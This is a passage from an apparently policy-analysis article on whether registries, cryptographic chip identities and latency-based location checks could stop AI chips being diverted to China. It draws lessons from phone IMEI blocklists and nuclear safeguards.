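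False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a registry covers a million chips, of which 10,000 have been diverted, and location checks flag 900 of those. If the checks also wrongly flag 1% of the other 990,000, because of a slow connection or an unreported move between buildings, they produce 9,900 false alarms. Only one in 12 flagged chips would actually have been diverted. A regulator that shut down every flagged chip would mostly harm innocent companies, just as phone operators would mostly harm innocent users if they blocked every duplicate IMEI. Asking the company for an explanation, then inspecting if the answer is unconvincing, would do much less damage.

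A registry's own staff are another risk. Indonesian police alleged that officials helped put smuggled phones on the official list, saving about 1.8 million rupiah (roughly $115) in tax per phone. A false entry for a $37,000 chip could be worth far more, so bribes could be larger too. Requiring two agencies to approve each entry would make corruption harder. Publishing a fingerprint of the registry, as in the proposal for TSMC, would expose later tampering.

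### Would a cryptographic identity cure the IMEI's weakness?

A network accepts whatever IMEI a handset sends. An AI chip that had to sign a random number with a secret key would be much harder to impersonate, because someone who had copied only its serial number could not produce the signature.

AI chips already have an advantage over phones in this respect. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 relies on keys fused into it during manufacture. Companies use these keys to confirm that a rented chip is running the right software.

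Extracting the key would defeat the test. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. A determined attacker with specialised tools might still extract it. CNAS warns that commercial chip security is not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware. *PAL\*M* (2026), which presents a system for proving facts about AI models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, such as swapping one chip for another. A registry can't make those assumptions, because a smuggler's customer has the chip and plenty of time.

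The key also doesn't show where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about Nvidia's identity system. Timing the chip's reply can help narrow down its location, because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply eight milliseconds after sending its challenge, the round trip is at most 2,400 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,200 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

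A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. A delay greatly enlarges the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole world, which AI Frontiers suggests could itself alert regulators to tampering. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the method would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommends combining it with a central registry.

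CSET compared five ways to check a chip's location and concluded that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. Feldgoise still calls inspections a useful supplement, particularly for following up a warning, and says timed signals have serious limitations.

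A correct reply doesn't show who controls the chip. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. A location check could confirm that their chips were in California without revealing the Chinese ownership. A registry would need to record who ultimately owns each company and who uses its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests that exporters search corporate filings for hidden links before a sale, but notes that this can't monitor buyers afterwards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes random visits to check that the registered owner still has control.

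Cryptography also reveals nothing about a chip that never replies. Avellar notes that timed signals offer little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. If owners had to switch on new chips by a deadline or explain the delay, inspectors would know which owners to visit. Some honest owners keep their chips offline for security, and inspectors would have to visit them too.

### Where a registry would lose most diverted chips

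The chance that the authorities act on a diverted chip is the product of four shares: the share of diverted chips that are on the registry, the share of registered chips that have to present an identity, the share of those that someone notices are in the wrong place or hands, and the share of those that investigators follow up. The numbers in this table are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent.

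| Case | Registered | Present an identity | Noticed as wrong | Followed up | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | about 4% |
| Complete registration | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Every warning followed up | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | about 9% |
| Most chips present an identity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | about 38% |
| Most chips present an identity and every warning followed up | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | about 77% |

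With these inputs, completing the registry barely raises the chance of action, while making most chips present an identity multiplies it by nine. Extra investigators help much more once that identity check is in place.

India's figures from early 2025 show that 62% of reported phones were blocked, 61% of the blocked phones were traced, and 22% of the traced phones were recovered, which is about 8% of all reported phones. The last step lost the largest share because phones have to connect to a network, which makes them traceable, but police aren't required to pursue them. A chip registry would probably lose the largest share at the checkpoint.

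The inputs must describe diverted chips, which may differ greatly from chips in general. Suppose 90% of a million chips present an identity, but 9,000 of the 10,000 diverted chips are among the 10% that don't. The calculation should then use 0.10, the share of diverted chips that present an identity. Such a difference is quite likely, because smugglers will seek out customers and countries exempt from the check.

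The steps also affect each other, because more warnings help only if the agency has time to follow them up. With 10,000 diverted chips, the starting point produces 855 warnings, and investigators follow up about 428 of them. Raising the second share to 0.90 produces 7,695 warnings, but if the agency still had time for only 428, the chance of action would stay at about 4%. This is a real danger. Avellar reports that BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. Chips have an advantage over phones here because a single investigation can cover a whole shipment, and the 7,695 warnings might come from only a few dozen buyers.

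### Is the phone system the wrong precedent?

A critic could argue that phones are a misleading comparison because a chip registry polices owners, whereas a phone register serves them. A phone's owner, the network operator and the police all want to stop the thief, at least in principle, but a chip's owner may be the smuggler, and a foreign government may want the smuggling to succeed.

The comparison with phones can make chips seem harder to identify than they are, because millions of IMEIs have been copied, whereas nobody can build counterfeit accelerators in a workshop. It can also make diversion seem too easy to detect. India has succeeded in tracing phones, but chips don't have to join a public network as phones do. A critic of the comparison would look instead to nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check a country's declared material against what they find and assume from the start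 that the owner may be cheating.

Rates from the phone record can't predict rates for chips. Nuclear safeguards are a better model than phone registers for inspections, but they are less useful for mass-produced goods that, like phones and chips, pass through resellers, break down and are resold second-hand.

Several failures of phone registers also had little to do with who owned the phone. Police in Delhi and Telangana used the same register, but Delhi's recovered a far smaller share of the phones they traced. The alleged fraud in Indonesia took place inside the official list. In Britain, BT Cellnet argued against joining the shared blocklist by citing an estimate of duplicate IMEIs far higher than what the industry later found there.

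A similar argument is under way over chips. According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations want location technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act takes effect. The Fund replies that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. The British case is a reason to test such claims independently, though it doesn't show that the trade associations are wrong. A reasonable start would be a trial with one exporter and a few thousand chips, in which testers deliberately try to deceive the system.

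In the table below, "sourced" means published work on chips supports the row's main point, and "inferred" means the point is based on experience with phone registers and general reasoning.

| Feature | Phone experience | Does it transfer to chips? | Design choice it implies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who reports the problem | Victims report thefts | No, because buyer and seller both want the deal | Require notice of every transfer and reward whistleblowers | Sourced |
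| A checkpoint | Networks obtain the IMEI when a phone connects | No, because a chip can run in private | Check locations regularly and visit owners whose chips don't reply | Partly inferred |
| Proof of identity | Networks accept any IMEI a handset sends | The weakness is avoidable | Test a secret key inside the chip | Sourced |
| Manufacturers' records | GSMA knows the models but not the individual phones | Chips are easier, with few factories | Register each chip at the factory and inspect production | Sourced |
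| Owners | Millions of individuals had to follow the rules | Chips are easier, but the largest owners are the least likely smugglers | Concentrate checks on resellers and little-known buyers | Partly inferred |
| Repair | New parts changed or duplicated IMEIs | Partly, through false reports of broken chips | Read each chip's number before writing it off | Inferred |
| Hardware already in use | Amnesties protected clones and smuggled phones | Yes | Check late declarations against the first sale | Inferred |
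| Countries outside the system | Blocked phones worked abroad | Yes | Recruit the countries that chips pass through | Inferred |
| False matches | Blocking a shared IMEI cut off innocent owners | Yes, mainly as false location alarms | Ask for an explanation and inspect before imposing penalties | Inferred |
| Corrupt entries | Indonesian officials allegedly helped to list smuggled phones | Yes, with more money at stake | Require two approvals and publish a fingerprint of the records | Inferred |
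| Follow-up | Recovery rates varied widely between Indian states | Yes | Pay for investigators as well as the database | Sourced |
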